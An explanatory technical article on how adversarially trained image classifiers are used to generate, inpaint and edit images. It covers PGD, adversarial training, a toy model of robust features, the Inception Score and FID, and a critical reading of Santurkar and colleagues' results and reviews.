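# Robust image classifiers used to generate, repair and edit images

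## Adversarial training and why it changes what gradient ascent draws

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of categories, such as "goldfish" or "school bus". Modern classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic. Training adjusts the constants in that arithmetic, called weights, until the outputs match the labels on a large collection of example pictures. One can also hold the weights fixed and change the pixels, searching for a picture that the network puts firmly in a chosen category. With a standard classifier, trained only to label unaltered images correctly, this search usually ends in something close to noise. Recognisable features of the category appear when the classifier is robust, meaning it was trained to keep its label correct under any small change to the image within a set limit. Since 2019 researchers have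 used this to generate pictures, fill in missing regions, enlarge small images and edit photographs.

### Scores and gradients

A colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels, with a red, green and blue value for each pixel, is a list of 150,528 numbers, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. From that list the network computes one number per category, the class score (or logit), and the highest score gives the label. A formula called the softmax converts scores into probabilities that sum to one:

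$$P_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}}$$

Scores of 5, 3 and 0 for three categories become probabilities of about 88%, 12% and 0.6%. Training lowers a loss, typically the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct label. Here the loss is 0.13 if the first category is correct and 5.1 if the third is.

The gradient of a class score with respect to the pixels measures how fast the score would rise if one of the 150,528 numbers increased slightly and the rest stayed the same, for each number in turn. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients for the weights during training, computes all these rates in a single backward pass. If the score were a weighted sum of the pixels, the gradient would be the weights, the same for every image. In a deep network, the gradient is accurate only near the current image, so gradient ascent takes a small step in the direction of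 the gradient, recomputes it and steps again.

### Drawing with a standard classifier

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, did this with a network they had trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. They looked for the image $I$ that solves

$$\arg\max_I \; S_c(I) - \lambda \lVert I \rVert_2^2$$

where the second term penalises extreme pixel values. They started from a blank image and raised the score, not the probability, because the probability of "goldfish" also goes up when the scores of the other 999 classes go down. Pictures that maximised the probability came out less clear. Those that maximised the score showed pieces of a class, a dog's face or a fox's ears, sometimes several times over in one frame.

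Without the penalty, gradient ascent produced mostly unrecognisable images in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014). It started from the average ImageNet picture plus a little noise and continued until the network gave the target class 99.99% probability. Nguyen and colleagues also fooled networks without gradients, by mutating images at random and keeping whichever scored highest. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, fewer than 50 rounds of this produced static that the network labelled as a digit with 99.99% probability. Static worked less well on ImageNet, reaching a median of 22% after 20,000 rounds, but images built from regular patterns reached a median of 88% after 5,000. Many of these contain one detail typical of the target class, such as the red stitching on a white background that makes up most of the "baseball".

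Their leading explanation is that a classifier learns only where the boundaries between classes run, not how probable an image is as a photograph. The region on the "lion" side of every boundary is far larger than the part that real photographs of lions occupy, so an optimiser can end up well outside that part. Adding the fooling images to the training set as a separate class did not reliably solve the problem. On ImageNet, one round cut the median confidence from 88% to 12%, but on the digits fifteen rounds made no difference.

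Later researchers therefore supplied the missing knowledge from outside the classifier. In 2015 Alexander Mordvintsev, Christopher Olah and Mike Tyka at Google published "Inceptionism", soon better known as DeepDream, which exaggerates whatever patterns a network already responds to in a picture. Work of this kind kept the images legible by penalising sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, or by smoothing the image between steps with filters that leave edges intact. From 2016 Nguyen and others searched over the inputs of a second network that had learned to output natural-looking images, so that every candidate looked plausible. *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues, 2019) classes these aids as priors and regularisers, and its own toolkit uses none of them. The aids improve the pictures but make it hard to tell how much of a picture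 comes from the classifier.

### Adversarial examples and projected gradient descent

The pixel gradient is also the standard tool for breaking a classifier. An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered, usually imperceptibly, so that a classifier mislabels it. To make "imperceptibly" precise, researchers set a perturbation budget ε, the largest permitted distance between the altered and the original image. Two ways of measuring the distance dominate. Writing δ for the list of pixel changes,

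$$\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|, \qquad \lVert \delta \rVert_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

An ℓ∞ budget of 0.005 lets every value in the picture change by up to 0.005. An ℓ2 budget of 1 limits the combined change across all 150,528 values, so it allows either a change of about 0.0026 in every value or a change from 0 to 1 in a single value if the rest stay the same.

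The usual way to find a damaging change within the budget is projected gradient descent (PGD). It goes like this:

1. Start from the original image, or from a random point within the budget around it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels.
3. Take a step of size α that raises the loss. Under an ℓ∞ budget this usually means moving every value by α, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. Under an ℓ2 budget it means moving along the gradient itself, rescaled to length α.
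4. If the image has left the budget, pull it back to the nearest point inside. For ℓ∞ that means clipping each change to ±ε, and for ℓ2 shrinking the whole change to length ε.
5. Return to step 2, a fixed number of times.

In symbols the ℓ∞ version is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)$$

with θ for the weights, y for the correct label and Π for the pulling back. (The "descent" in the name is descent on the negative of the loss.) This attack is untargeted, since any wrong label will do. A targeted attack instead lowers the loss on a label of the attacker's choosing. Image synthesis uses this second form with a much larger budget, and the starting picture is then called the seed image.

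### Adversarial training

Ordinary training picks the weights that minimise the average loss over the training images:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[L(\theta, x, y)\right]$$

Adversarial training puts a second optimisation inside the first:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The inner problem is to find the change to each image, within the training budget, that raises the loss most. The outer problem is to adjust the weights so that the loss stays low on the changed images. In practice, training alternates between the two. For each batch, it runs PGD against the current weights, replaces the images with their altered versions, keeps the true labels and makes an ordinary weight update. Santurkar and colleagues ran seven attack steps before each update, which adds substantially to the computation.

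It isn't obvious that this should work, because gradient steps can't provably solve the inner problem. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The attacks ended at many different points but with nearly the same loss, and there were no extreme outliers. From this they argued that a network that withstands PGD should withstand any attack that relies on gradients alone. Under the strongest attacks they tried, their best networks kept more than 89% accuracy on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.

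### A toy model: one strong feature, many weak ones

The connection between adversarial training and pictures comes from *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018), which sets up a problem small enough to work by hand. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each of d weak features is drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small, so each favours the right answer only slightly.

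With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.04, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label 51.6% of the time. Averaging all 10,000 weak features reduces the standard deviation of the noise a hundredfold, to 0.01, but leaves the shift toward the correct sign at 0.04. That shift is now four standard deviations, so the sign of the average is right more than 99.99% of the time, compared with 95% for the strong feature. Training for accuracy alone will therefore produce a classifier that relies on the average.

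An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.08, twice the push, can move every weak feature by 0.08 against the label. This change is tiny compared with the noise in any one feature, but it shifts their mean from 0.04 on the right side to 0.04 on the wrong side, so their average, which almost always gave the right label, now almost always gives the wrong one. The strong feature only falls from 1 to 0.92 and keeps its sign, so a classifier that uses it alone is still 95% accurate.

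A cleverer mixture of the two kinds of feature does not escape. Tsipras and colleagues prove that a classifier with standard accuracy of at least 1 − δ (δ here is an error rate) has accuracy under this attack of at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

which for p = 0.95 is 19δ. At 99% standard accuracy the ceiling is 19%, and at 96% it is 76%. The numbers show where the bound comes from. After the attack, a +1 example with a correct strong feature looks just like an honest −1 example whose strong feature happens to be wrong. Such honest examples make up 5% of the −1 class. A classifier with a 1% error rate can answer "+1" on at most a fifth of them, so it also answers "+1" on at most a fifth of the attacked examples, where that would be correct. A fifth of 95% is 19%.

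The training objective determines which classifier is learned. For a soft-margin support vector machine, a standard linear classifier, minimising the ordinary loss provably gives over 99% accuracy on clean data and under 1% on attacked data. Minimising the adversarial loss instead gives 95% on both for any attack budget below 1, which requires the classifier to drop the weak features.

The gradient of a linear score is its weights, so the toy model also predicts what gradient ascent will draw. On the averaging classifier, ascent changes 10,000 weak features by the same tiny amount and leaves the strong one unchanged. On the robust classifier, it changes only the strong feature. If strong features are the ones people notice, such as stripes, beaks or ears, the averaging classifier's image will look like faint static and the robust classifier's will look like an animal.

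The conclusion depends heavily on that "if", and the toy model is built to make robustness and accuracy conflict, since no classifier for it can be both robust and more than 95% accurate. The conclusion also depends on the ℓ∞ budget. Measured in ℓ2, reversing the average takes a change of 4 (0.04 times the square root of 10,000), while flipping the strong feature takes only 1, so the strong feature would flip first. Santurkar and colleagues trained their classifiers on ℓ2 budgets, so the toy model is only an analogy for them. Some evidence suggests that the analogy holds on real images. Tsipras and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell a handwritten 5 from a 7 and found that the standard one gave weight even to weakly correlated pixels, while the robust one ignored pixels below a certain threshold of correlation. Ordinary training on the well-correlated pixels alone also produced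 a robust classifier. They also found that when larger networks were trained on a full training set, standard accuracy fell as the perturbation budget used in training grew. With very few training images, adversarial training helped, especially on MNIST.

### What large changes look like

The same paper then examined the gradients of deep networks. The gradients of standard classifiers looked like noise when displayed as images, while those of robust classifiers followed edges and other visible structure in the photograph, with no processing beyond rescaling and clipping. Researchers now call pixel gradients "perceptually aligned" when following them produces changes that people recognise as features of a class.

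Next they ran PGD with perturbation budgets mostly far larger than any used in training. Restricted ImageNet, in the table below, is a set of nine broad animal classes built from ImageNet.

| Dataset | Norm | Training budget | Budget for large changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ℓ∞ | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| MNIST | ℓ2 | 1.5 | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ | 4/255 (about 0.016) | 0.125 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 | 0.314 | 4.7 |
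| Restricted ImageNet | ℓ∞ | 0.005 | 0.25 |
| Restricted ImageNet | ℓ2 | 1 | 40 |

The large changes had the same size limit for standard and robust classifiers. Images altered using the standard classifiers still looked like the originals with added noise, while those altered using the robust classifiers took on features of a different class, often so clearly that a person would assign them to it. Blending the original and altered images in varying proportions produced a smooth and fairly plausible transition from one animal to another, which until then had mostly required a model built to generate images.

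These attacks were untargeted. PGD only increased the loss, and the classifier and the photograph determined which class emerged. A year later, Santurkar and colleagues used PGD for synthesis by aiming it at a class they chose, and found that the result resembled that class. On Restricted ImageNet, they took 500 steps with a budget of 300. Spread evenly over a 224 × 224 picture, that budget would change every value by 0.77 on a scale of 0 to 1, so it hardly constrained the result. Tsipras and colleagues credit Andrew Ross and Finale Doshi-Velez with seeing a similar effect earlier, on a small scale. After training that penalised large gradients, targeted examples in digit and character recognition came to resemble the target class.

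Tsipras and colleagues argue that people do not react to tiny pixel changes and adversarial training forces the network to ignore them too, so any change that still affects its output must be visible to people. This is plausible but less rigorous than the toy model. A network that ignores small changes may still respond to large changes other than the ones a person would pick, and the evidence in 2018 was a set of example pictures for the reader to judge. Tsipras and colleagues called the gradient experiments exploratory. Researchers have since disputed whether standard networks really cannot produce such pictures.

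### Two scores for generated images

Example pictures are not enough to compare methods, and most work on generated images reports at least one of two automatic scores. Both scores rely on Inception, a standard classifier for the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues (2016), in *Improved Techniques for Training GANs*, introduced the Inception Score (IS). (A GAN, or generative adversarial network, is an image generator that learns by trying to fool a second network whose job is to spot fakes.) The score rewards two things. Inception should put each image clearly in one class, and the images together should cover many classes:

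$$\mathrm{IS} = \exp\left(\mathbb{E}_x\, \mathrm{KL}\left(p(y|x)\,\Vert\,p(y)\right)\right)$$

Here p(y|x) is the list of class probabilities for one image, p(y) is the average of those lists over all the images, and KL is a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. The score ranges from 1, when every image gets the same probabilities, to 1,000, when each image gets 100% for a single class and all 1,000 classes appear equally often. Salimans and colleagues found that the score correlated well with human ratings and recommended using about 50,000 samples.

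IS does not compare generated images with real photographs, so repeating one good image per class would get a perfect score, as would a suitable selection of memorised training images. The score also depends on which copy of Inception is used. *A Note on the Inception Score* (Barratt and Sharma, 2018) reports scores of 11.2, 9.7 and 10.9 for the same 50,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, using three versions with similar accuracy. Barratt and Sharma also took images of random noise, moved each towards one of the 1,000 classes with 100 tiny gradient steps on Inception itself, and got a score of 986. Generating images by gradient ascent on a classifier's class score is a closely related method. The classifier is normally not Inception, but adversarial examples often transfer between networks, so a high IS is weaker evidence of quality for these images than for a GAN's.

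The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) brings in real images. Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, proposed to stop Inception just short of its class scores, where it describes each picture by 2,048 numbers. One computes the mean μ and the covariance Σ (how the 2,048 numbers vary together) for a large set of real images and again for the generated ones, treats both sets as multidimensional bell curves, and measures the distance between the two:

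$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert_2^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

The subscripts stand for real and generated images, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A lower FID is better, and it is zero when the means and covariances agree. When Heusel and colleagues damaged photographs of faces with noise, blur, black rectangles or swirls, FID rose steadily with the damage, while IS fluctuated, stayed flat or, in the worst cases, moved in the wrong direction.

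FID can also miss differences between real and generated images. It assumes that Inception's features follow a bell curve, but *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (2026) cites tests on standard datasets that reject this assumption. It compares only the features' mean and covariance, which two different sets of pictures can share. Inception was also trained for recognition, which teaches a network to disregard texture and sharpness, and *Evaluating Generative Models via One-Dimensional Code Distributions* (2026) points out that people are sensitive to both. The best generators now get better FID scores than real photographs. In *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026) report that ImageNet's validation photographs score 1.68 against the training set. They trained a generator directly on FID and lowered its score to 0.72, but they note that people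 can still easily tell generated images from real ones.

Small differences in FID between papers mean little, because the estimate's bias varies with the generator under test, and resizing or compressing the images differently can move the score by several points. According to *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (2026), degrading the images further can improve the score in extreme cases.

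## Generating an image of a chosen class

Gradient ascent has no randomness in it. From the same starting image and towards the same class it always arrives at the same picture, so on its own it can't produce a variety of samples. Santurkar and colleagues got variety by starting each run from a different random image, one that already has roughly the colours of the class. PGD then changes this seed image to make the class more probable:

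$$x = \arg\min_{\lVert x'-x_0\rVert_2 \le \varepsilon} L(x', y), \qquad x_0 \sim \mathcal{G}_y$$

Here y is the target class, $x_0$ is the seed image, drawn from that class's seed distribution $\mathcal{G}_y$, and ε is the synthesis budget. L is the training loss with y as the label. The classifier is a ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer network. Its weights stay fixed throughout, and the method uses no other network.

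### The seed

The seeds come from a multivariate normal distribution, or Gaussian, the many-dimensional version of the bell curve. Fitting one to a class takes two averages over its training images:

$$\mu_y = \mathbb{E}[x], \qquad \Sigma_y = \mathbb{E}\left[(x-\mu_y)(x-\mu_y)^\top\right]$$

The mean is the average picture of the class, and the covariance has an entry for every pair of pixel values. The covariance captures, for example, whether goldfish photographs with a blue top left corner tend to have a blue top right corner too. For pictures of 224 × 224 pixels, the matrix would have 22.7 billion entries. Santurkar and colleagues shrank large images to 56 × 56 pixels before fitting, which reduces the number of entries to 89 million. They drew a small random image from the fitted Gaussian and enlarged it by turning each pixel into a 4 × 4 block.

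One can work out from the formula what such a seed contains. Drawing from this Gaussian is equivalent to taking the average picture and adding every training image's difference from it, each multiplied by its own random number $z_i$ from a standard normal distribution:

$$x_0 = \mu_y + \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i\,(x_i - \mu_y)$$

ImageNet has about 1,200 training images per class, so each photograph typically has a weight of about 3% in the seed, positive or negative. The seed is therefore a faint blend of the whole class, with plausible colours but coarse blocks instead of detail.

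A Gaussian has a single peak, so it fits some classes badly. Suppose half the photographs of a fish show it under water and half show it in an angler's hands, and the blue value of a background pixel is near 0.8 in the first half and near 0.2 in the second. The fitted Gaussian has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3, so the most common seeds have a middling blue that neither kind of photograph contains. Santurkar and colleagues suggest using a mixture of Gaussians for each class instead. They also point out that a seed can come from any source, including a program that lays out particular shapes or colours.

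### The sixty steps

Each step begins with the gradient of the loss. With $S_k$ for the class scores and $P_k$ for the probabilities, the direction that lowers the loss fastest is

$$-\nabla_x L = \sum_{k \ne y} P_k\left(\nabla_x S_y - \nabla_x S_k\right)$$

A step in this direction raises the target class's score relative to the scores of the other classes, and the most probable of those classes count most. If the classifier at first gives most of the probability to "coral reef", the early steps towards "goldfish" remove signs of a reef as well as add signs of a fish. Santurkar and colleagues describe their method as maximising class scores, but it maximises a probability. With a standard network, Simonyan and colleagues got less clear pictures by maximising the probability than by maximising the score.

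As the probability of the target class approaches 1, the probabilities of the other classes approach zero, and the gradient shrinks with them. Plain gradient descent would then almost stop, but PGD rescales every gradient to the full step length. The code in *Input manipulation with pre-trained models*, a guide to the group's software library, shows this rescaling. An image that the classifier already labels "goldfish" with 99.99% probability therefore continues to change by a full step each time until the steps run out. The code also keeps every pixel value between 0 and 1.

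Santurkar and colleagues took 60 steps to generate each picture, and each step required a forward and a backward pass through the classifier. A GAN needs one forward pass through its generator. Training took more computation than generation. They trained the ImageNet classifier for 110 passes through the 1.2 million photographs. In each pass, every photograph required seven gradient computations for the attack and one for the weight update, which makes about a billion in all. They describe robust training on the full ImageNet as challenging and computationally demanding, which is why they say they also used Restricted ImageNet. However, they told the reviewers at NeurIPS, the machine learning conference that accepted the paper, that the method scales easily to larger datasets, unlike GANs. The two statements are compatible if "easily" refers to the amount of tuning, since they used the standard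 training settings without searching for better ones.

### How far synthesis goes beyond training

An ℓ2 budget is hard to picture. Dividing it by the square root of the number of pixel values gives the change per value when every value changes by the same amount, and multiplying by 255 converts that to the grey levels in which computers usually store images. For the ImageNet classifier,

$$\frac{3}{\sqrt{150{,}528}} \times 255 \approx 2.0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{40}{\sqrt{150{,}528}} \times 255 \approx 26$$

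| Dataset | Training budget (grey levels per value) | Synthesis budget (grey levels per value) | Ratio | Synthesis steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 (2.3) | 30 (138) | 60 | 60 of size 0.5 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 3.5 (2.3) | 40 (26) | 11 | 60 of size 1 |
| ImageNet | 3 (2.0) | 40 (26) | 13 | 60 of size 1 |

A change of two grey levels in every value is invisible, while a change of 26 would be obvious. If the whole change is instead concentrated in a few pixels, an ℓ2 distance of 3 can turn three pixels from black to white, because each pixel has three values and changing nine values from 0 to 1 gives a distance of √9 = 3. A distance of 40 can do the same to 533 pixels, a patch of about 23 × 23, or 1% of the picture.

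The ratios are upper limits. Sixty steps of size 1 cover a distance of 60 if they all point the same way, but only 7.7 (the square root of 60) if each is at right angles to all the others. Santurkar and colleagues do not report how far their images moved. On CIFAR-10, 60 steps of size 0.5 cover at most 30, which is the whole budget, so the budget never limits the image. It would hardly do so even with larger steps, because no 32 × 32 image is more than 27.7 from a uniform mid-grey one.

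Adversarial training constrains the classifier only within the training budget of a training photograph, not at a distance of 40, and a seed isn't a photograph to begin with. Experiments show that the method still works there, but no theorem about the training predicts it. It helps that PGD takes small steps. Each step on ImageNet has length 1, a third of the training budget, and PGD recomputes the gradient after every one. The method therefore needs gradients that point to visible features at each of the 60 steps, even where the image looks nothing like a photograph.

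The size of the training budget seems to matter little within the range that Santurkar and colleagues tried. Doubling the CIFAR-10 budget from 0.5, a common benchmark, to 1.0 gave almost exactly the same results. For larger images, they scaled up the 0.5 roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of pixel values. The stated budget for Restricted ImageNet is 3.5, but the training settings list seven attack steps of 0.1, which can move an image at most 0.7 from where the attack starts. Unless the step size is a misprint or the attack started from random points, that classifier trained against much weaker attacks than its budget suggests, and the ratio of 11 is too low.

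The full ImageNet classifier labels only 45% of photographs correctly, though random guessing among 1,000 classes would be right just 0.1% of the time. The Inception networks that Barratt and Sharma compared get 76% to 78%, so the network that scores the generated images is much more accurate than the one that makes them. Labeling a photograph of a terrier correctly requires ranking the right breed above all the similar ones, but a classifier that often confuses two terrier breeds can still have the gradient it needs to draw a terrier, one that leads to fur and a muzzle. Santurkar and colleagues take the generated images as evidence that the classifier's internal features are rich enough for all 1,000 classes.

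### What the samples look like

Santurkar and colleagues show randomly selected samples rather than hand-picked ones, and they call the images diverse and realistic. In the published NeurIPS reviews of the paper, Reviewer 1 described a number of the images as very noisy and thought that some seemed to combine several pictures. The reviewer asked whether the method, the training or a shortage of data was responsible. Reviewer 3 liked the paper but found the word "realistic" a bit bombastic.

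Several features of the method probably contribute to the blending. The seed is already a blend of the class. The loss has no term for anatomy or the number of objects, so if two dog faces raise the probability of "dog" more than one, PGD will draw two. Simonyan and colleagues had seen the same repetition with a standard network. On Restricted ImageNet, the classes are also mixtures. "Dog" combines 118 ImageNet classes that the classifier never had to tell apart, so following its gradient can put one breed's ears on another breed's head.

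Noise is even less surprising, because the method omits the smoothing and penalties used in earlier work. The seeds have hard edges every four pixels, which the optimiser has to remove.

The deterministic search limits variety within a class. All the differences between two goldfish pictures come from their seeds, which differ mainly in colour and broad layout. A pose or viewpoint appears only if some seed leads to it. PGD also has no mechanism for matching how often features appear in real photographs. If one goldfish photograph in ten shows a bowl, a good generative model should draw a bowl about one time in ten, but PGD draws whatever raises the class probability fastest from the seed. Bowls may therefore appear in nearly every picture or in none, depending on whether they help raise that probability.

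### Two scores that disagree

Santurkar and colleagues compared their samples with those of BigGAN, a very large GAN from 2018 that was then the best ImageNet generator, and WGAN-GP, an older GAN. They computed IS from 50,000 samples per dataset, split equally among the classes.

| | Training photographs | BigGAN | WGAN-GP | Robust classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IS, ImageNet (higher is better) | 331.9 | 233.1 | 11.6 | 259.0 |
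| FID, ImageNet (lower is better) | – | 7.4 | – | 36.0 |
| IS, CIFAR-10 (higher is better) | 11.2 | 9.22 | 8.4 | 7.5 |

An off-the-shelf classifier beat BigGAN, the best ImageNet generator of its day, on IS but did much worse on FID. The IS comparison also mixes resolutions, since BigGAN's 233.1 is for 256 × 256 images and the classifier's 259.0 is for 224 × 224. BigGAN scores 166.5 at 128 × 128, so halving the resolution lowers its score by 67 points, more than twice the gap between the two methods. Santurkar and colleagues do not state the resolution for BigGAN's FID of 7.4.

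Barratt and Sharma's analysis makes it easier to see what the 259.0 measures. They show that the logarithm of IS is a difference between two entropies, which are measures of how spread out a set of probabilities is:

$$\ln \mathrm{IS} = H(y) - H(y|x)$$

The first term is the spread of classes over the whole collection, and the second is the average spread for a single image. Santurkar and colleagues used a robust classifier to generate all 1,000 classes equally often, which pushes the first term close to its maximum, provided Inception classifies the images as intended. The score then depends mainly on how confidently Inception classifies individual images. With even coverage, a score of 259 means that Inception's probabilities for a typical image are as concentrated as an even split among 3.9 classes (1,000 divided by 259). The corresponding figure is 4.3 for BigGAN and 3.0 for the training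 photographs. The score does not measure variety within a class, such as whether the fifty goldfish differ from one another.

Santurkar and colleagues explain the disagreement in a way that weakens their own result. They write that their samples are essentially adversarial examples, which are likely to transfer to Inception and produce the confident predictions that raise IS. A GAN, by contrast, is trained against a second network, which should bring its image statistics closer to those of photographs and lower its FID.

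A one-dimensional example from Barratt and Sharma shows how confidence and realism can separate even without any hidden patterns. There are two equally common classes. In one, a single number x follows a bell curve centred on −1, and in the other a bell curve centred on +1, both with variance 2. The ideal classifier gives the second class a probability of

$$P(+\,|\,x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

which rises for as long as x does. At x = 1, the centre of the class, it is only 73%, and at x = 10 it is 99.995%. Gradient ascent therefore carries every sample past the centre of its class and out the other side, and only the budget or the number of steps stops it. A generator that outputs −10 and +10 equally often has an IS of almost exactly 2, the maximum for two classes, while the real data score about 1.2. The Fréchet distance, computed from the mean and variance of x, is 0 for a generator that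 matches the data and about 68 for the one that outputs ±10.

Image classifiers have many more dimensions, but the same overshoot would give pictures that exaggerate everything typical of the class. Inception would label them confidently, but their feature statistics would not match those of real images. *Generative Robust Classification* (2022) later reported a measurement that fits this. Samples generated from an ordinary robust classifier by targeted PGD with steps of size 1.0 had an FID of 61.84 after seven steps and 66.15 after ten, so the extra steps made them less like real images. The paper trains a different kind of classifier to improve on these figures, and later classifiers trained both to generate and to label reach much lower FIDs.

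The scores don't distinguish between the two explanations, transferred patterns and exaggerated features. Adversarial training should remove much of the transferred patterning, but it covers changes of only about two grey levels per value, while synthesis may use 26, so both explanations remain possible. Specially constructed invisible noise can also raise FID enormously, so some of the gap between 36.0 and 7.4 could come from faint noise rather than malformed animals.

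If the high ImageNet score is due in large part to transfer between networks with the same labels, the robust classifier should lose its advantage on CIFAR-10. It does, scoring lower than even WGAN-GP, though this is only a partial check. Inception and the robust ImageNet classifier share the same 1,000 labels, so a class such as "goldfish" in one network has an exact counterpart in the other. CIFAR-10's ten classes have no such match in Inception. Barratt and Sharma found "hartebeest" and "milk can" among the ten labels that Inception favoured for CIFAR-10 photographs. Inception's probabilities for a real CIFAR-10 photograph are on average as spread out as an even split among 25 classes, compared with about 4 for an ImageNet validation photograph.

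The 60 steps still help on CIFAR-10. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021) reports an IS of 3.64 for images sampled from similar Gaussians without using a classifier, so 7.5 is about halfway between that and the 11.2 for real photographs. Santurkar and colleagues explain the difference between the datasets another way, arguing that a harder classification task forces the network to learn finer features. That would make the method work better on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. The Inception Score can't test this claim, because it also works differently on the two datasets.

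Reviewer 3 judged the ImageNet result more harshly, saying that the method "can't even scratch the surface of what BigGAN does" and that a metric that ranks it higher is meaningless. Santurkar and colleagues replied that it was somewhat unfair to accuse them of bragging, since they explain in the paper why the score is so high. The published version still describes the method as an improvement over BigGAN in IS, and gives its worse FID in the same sentence.

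Higher Inception Scores (IS) went with more convincing images in at least one GAN, so it is too strong to call the score meaningless in general. When Salimans and colleagues introduced IS, they asked paid online workers to distinguish CIFAR-10 photographs from their GAN's images. The workers were right 78.7% of the time, but only 71.4% of the time when the researchers kept just the 1% of images with the best scores. They also warned that IS is a rough guide, suitable only for evaluating models trained by some independent criterion, and that optimising it directly would produce adversarial examples.

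Barratt and Sharma later took the gradient steps that gave random noise a near-perfect IS and applied them to the output of a GAN trained on CIFAR-10. The IS rose to 900, when the best published scores were around 10, but the images looked no more natural than before. Santurkar and colleagues' case is milder because they did not optimize their images against Inception itself. But their network learned the same labels from the same photographs, so their procedure comes close to the use that Salimans and colleagues had ruled out. Their IS of 259.0 is therefore poor evidence that their samples are better than BigGAN's. It also does not settle Reviewer 3's main objection, that the paper never runs a standard classifier from the same seeds.

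## Filling in missing regions and enlarging small images

Unlike a generated image, a photograph with a missing region or one that survives only as a small copy has an original, so one can measure how close a repair comes to it. Santurkar and colleagues used robust classifiers for both tasks with the same PGD loop as for generation, changing only the starting image and the rule for staying close to it.

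### Inpainting

Inpainting means filling in a damaged part of a picture so that it looks plausible beside the rest. Santurkar and colleagues solve

$$x_I = \arg\min_{x'} \; L(x', y) + \lambda \lVert (x - x') \odot (1 - m) \rVert_2$$

Here x is the damaged image, y is its class, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The first term is the usual classification loss. The mask m is 1 for every value in the damaged region and 0 elsewhere, so the second term, weighted by the constant λ, penalizes only changes outside that region.

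For their experiments on Restricted ImageNet, they chose a random 60 × 60 patch in a 224 × 224 photograph and replaced it with the photograph's mean colour. This removes 10,800 of the 150,528 colour values, about 7%. The published settings list 0.1 steps of size 720. The number of steps must be a whole number, so the last two columns are almost certainly swapped, and the search takes 720 steps of size 0.1.

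Suppose the photograph shows a dog and the patch hides one ear. At the start x′ equals x, so the penalty is zero and the first step follows the class gradient alone, changing both the patch and the face next to it. From the second step on, the penalty pulls the pixels outside the patch back toward their original values. Because the penalty is a length, not a squared length, its gradient on those pixels has length λ however small the change is. If the class gradient there is shorter than λ, the pixels return to their original values, and if it is longer, they drift. With a squared penalty, they would always drift a little.

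The pull doesn't weaken close to the target, so a step can overshoot and the next must correct it. Short steps keep these overshoots too small to see, which may be why inpainting uses 720 steps of 0.1 while generation uses 60 steps of 0.5 or 1. Because PGD rescales every gradient to the full step length, a large λ makes most of each step go toward matching the known pixels, and the patch fills slowly. A small λ lets the classifier redraw undamaged parts of the photograph. Santurkar and colleagues give no value for λ.

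Their settings also include a synthesis budget of 21, which the formula omits. If the whole change falls inside the patch, that budget lets each value move by 0.20, a fifth of the range from black to white. Many patches of fur or grass need no more than that. But if the original patch was half black and half white and the fill is mid-grey, the original is at a distance of 52, so the search can't reach it.

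### Where the label comes from

The formula requires the picture's class label. Santurkar and colleagues write that the classifier can typically predict this label from the damaged picture, which is plausible when 93% of the picture is intact and there are only nine classes. It is less plausible when the animal is small and the patch covers it, because the classifier would then have to rely on the background. If it predicted the wrong animal, PGD would draw that animal.

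In the NeurIPS reviews of Santurkar and colleagues' paper, Reviewer 2 suggested including the class in the search and asked what would fill the hole if one deliberately chose a wrong class. The published paper contains neither experiment. Letting the search choose the class may not help much. The synthesis budget is six times the training budget, so PGD could probably reach a low loss for several of the nine classes. The final loss would then be a poor guide to which was right, so the label has to come from the image as it was before the search began.

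The same reviewer wanted the paper to state clearly that its method only handles tasks where the image belongs to a known class. A street scene with no main subject, or a photograph of something outside the training classes, has no matching class whose score the method can maximise.

### Good and bad failures

Santurkar and colleagues say that their repaired images look remarkably similar to the originals in content. They call a failure "good" if the filling suits the rest of the picture but differs from the original, as when a dog gets a different ear, and "bad" if a person can see at once that the filling is wrong.

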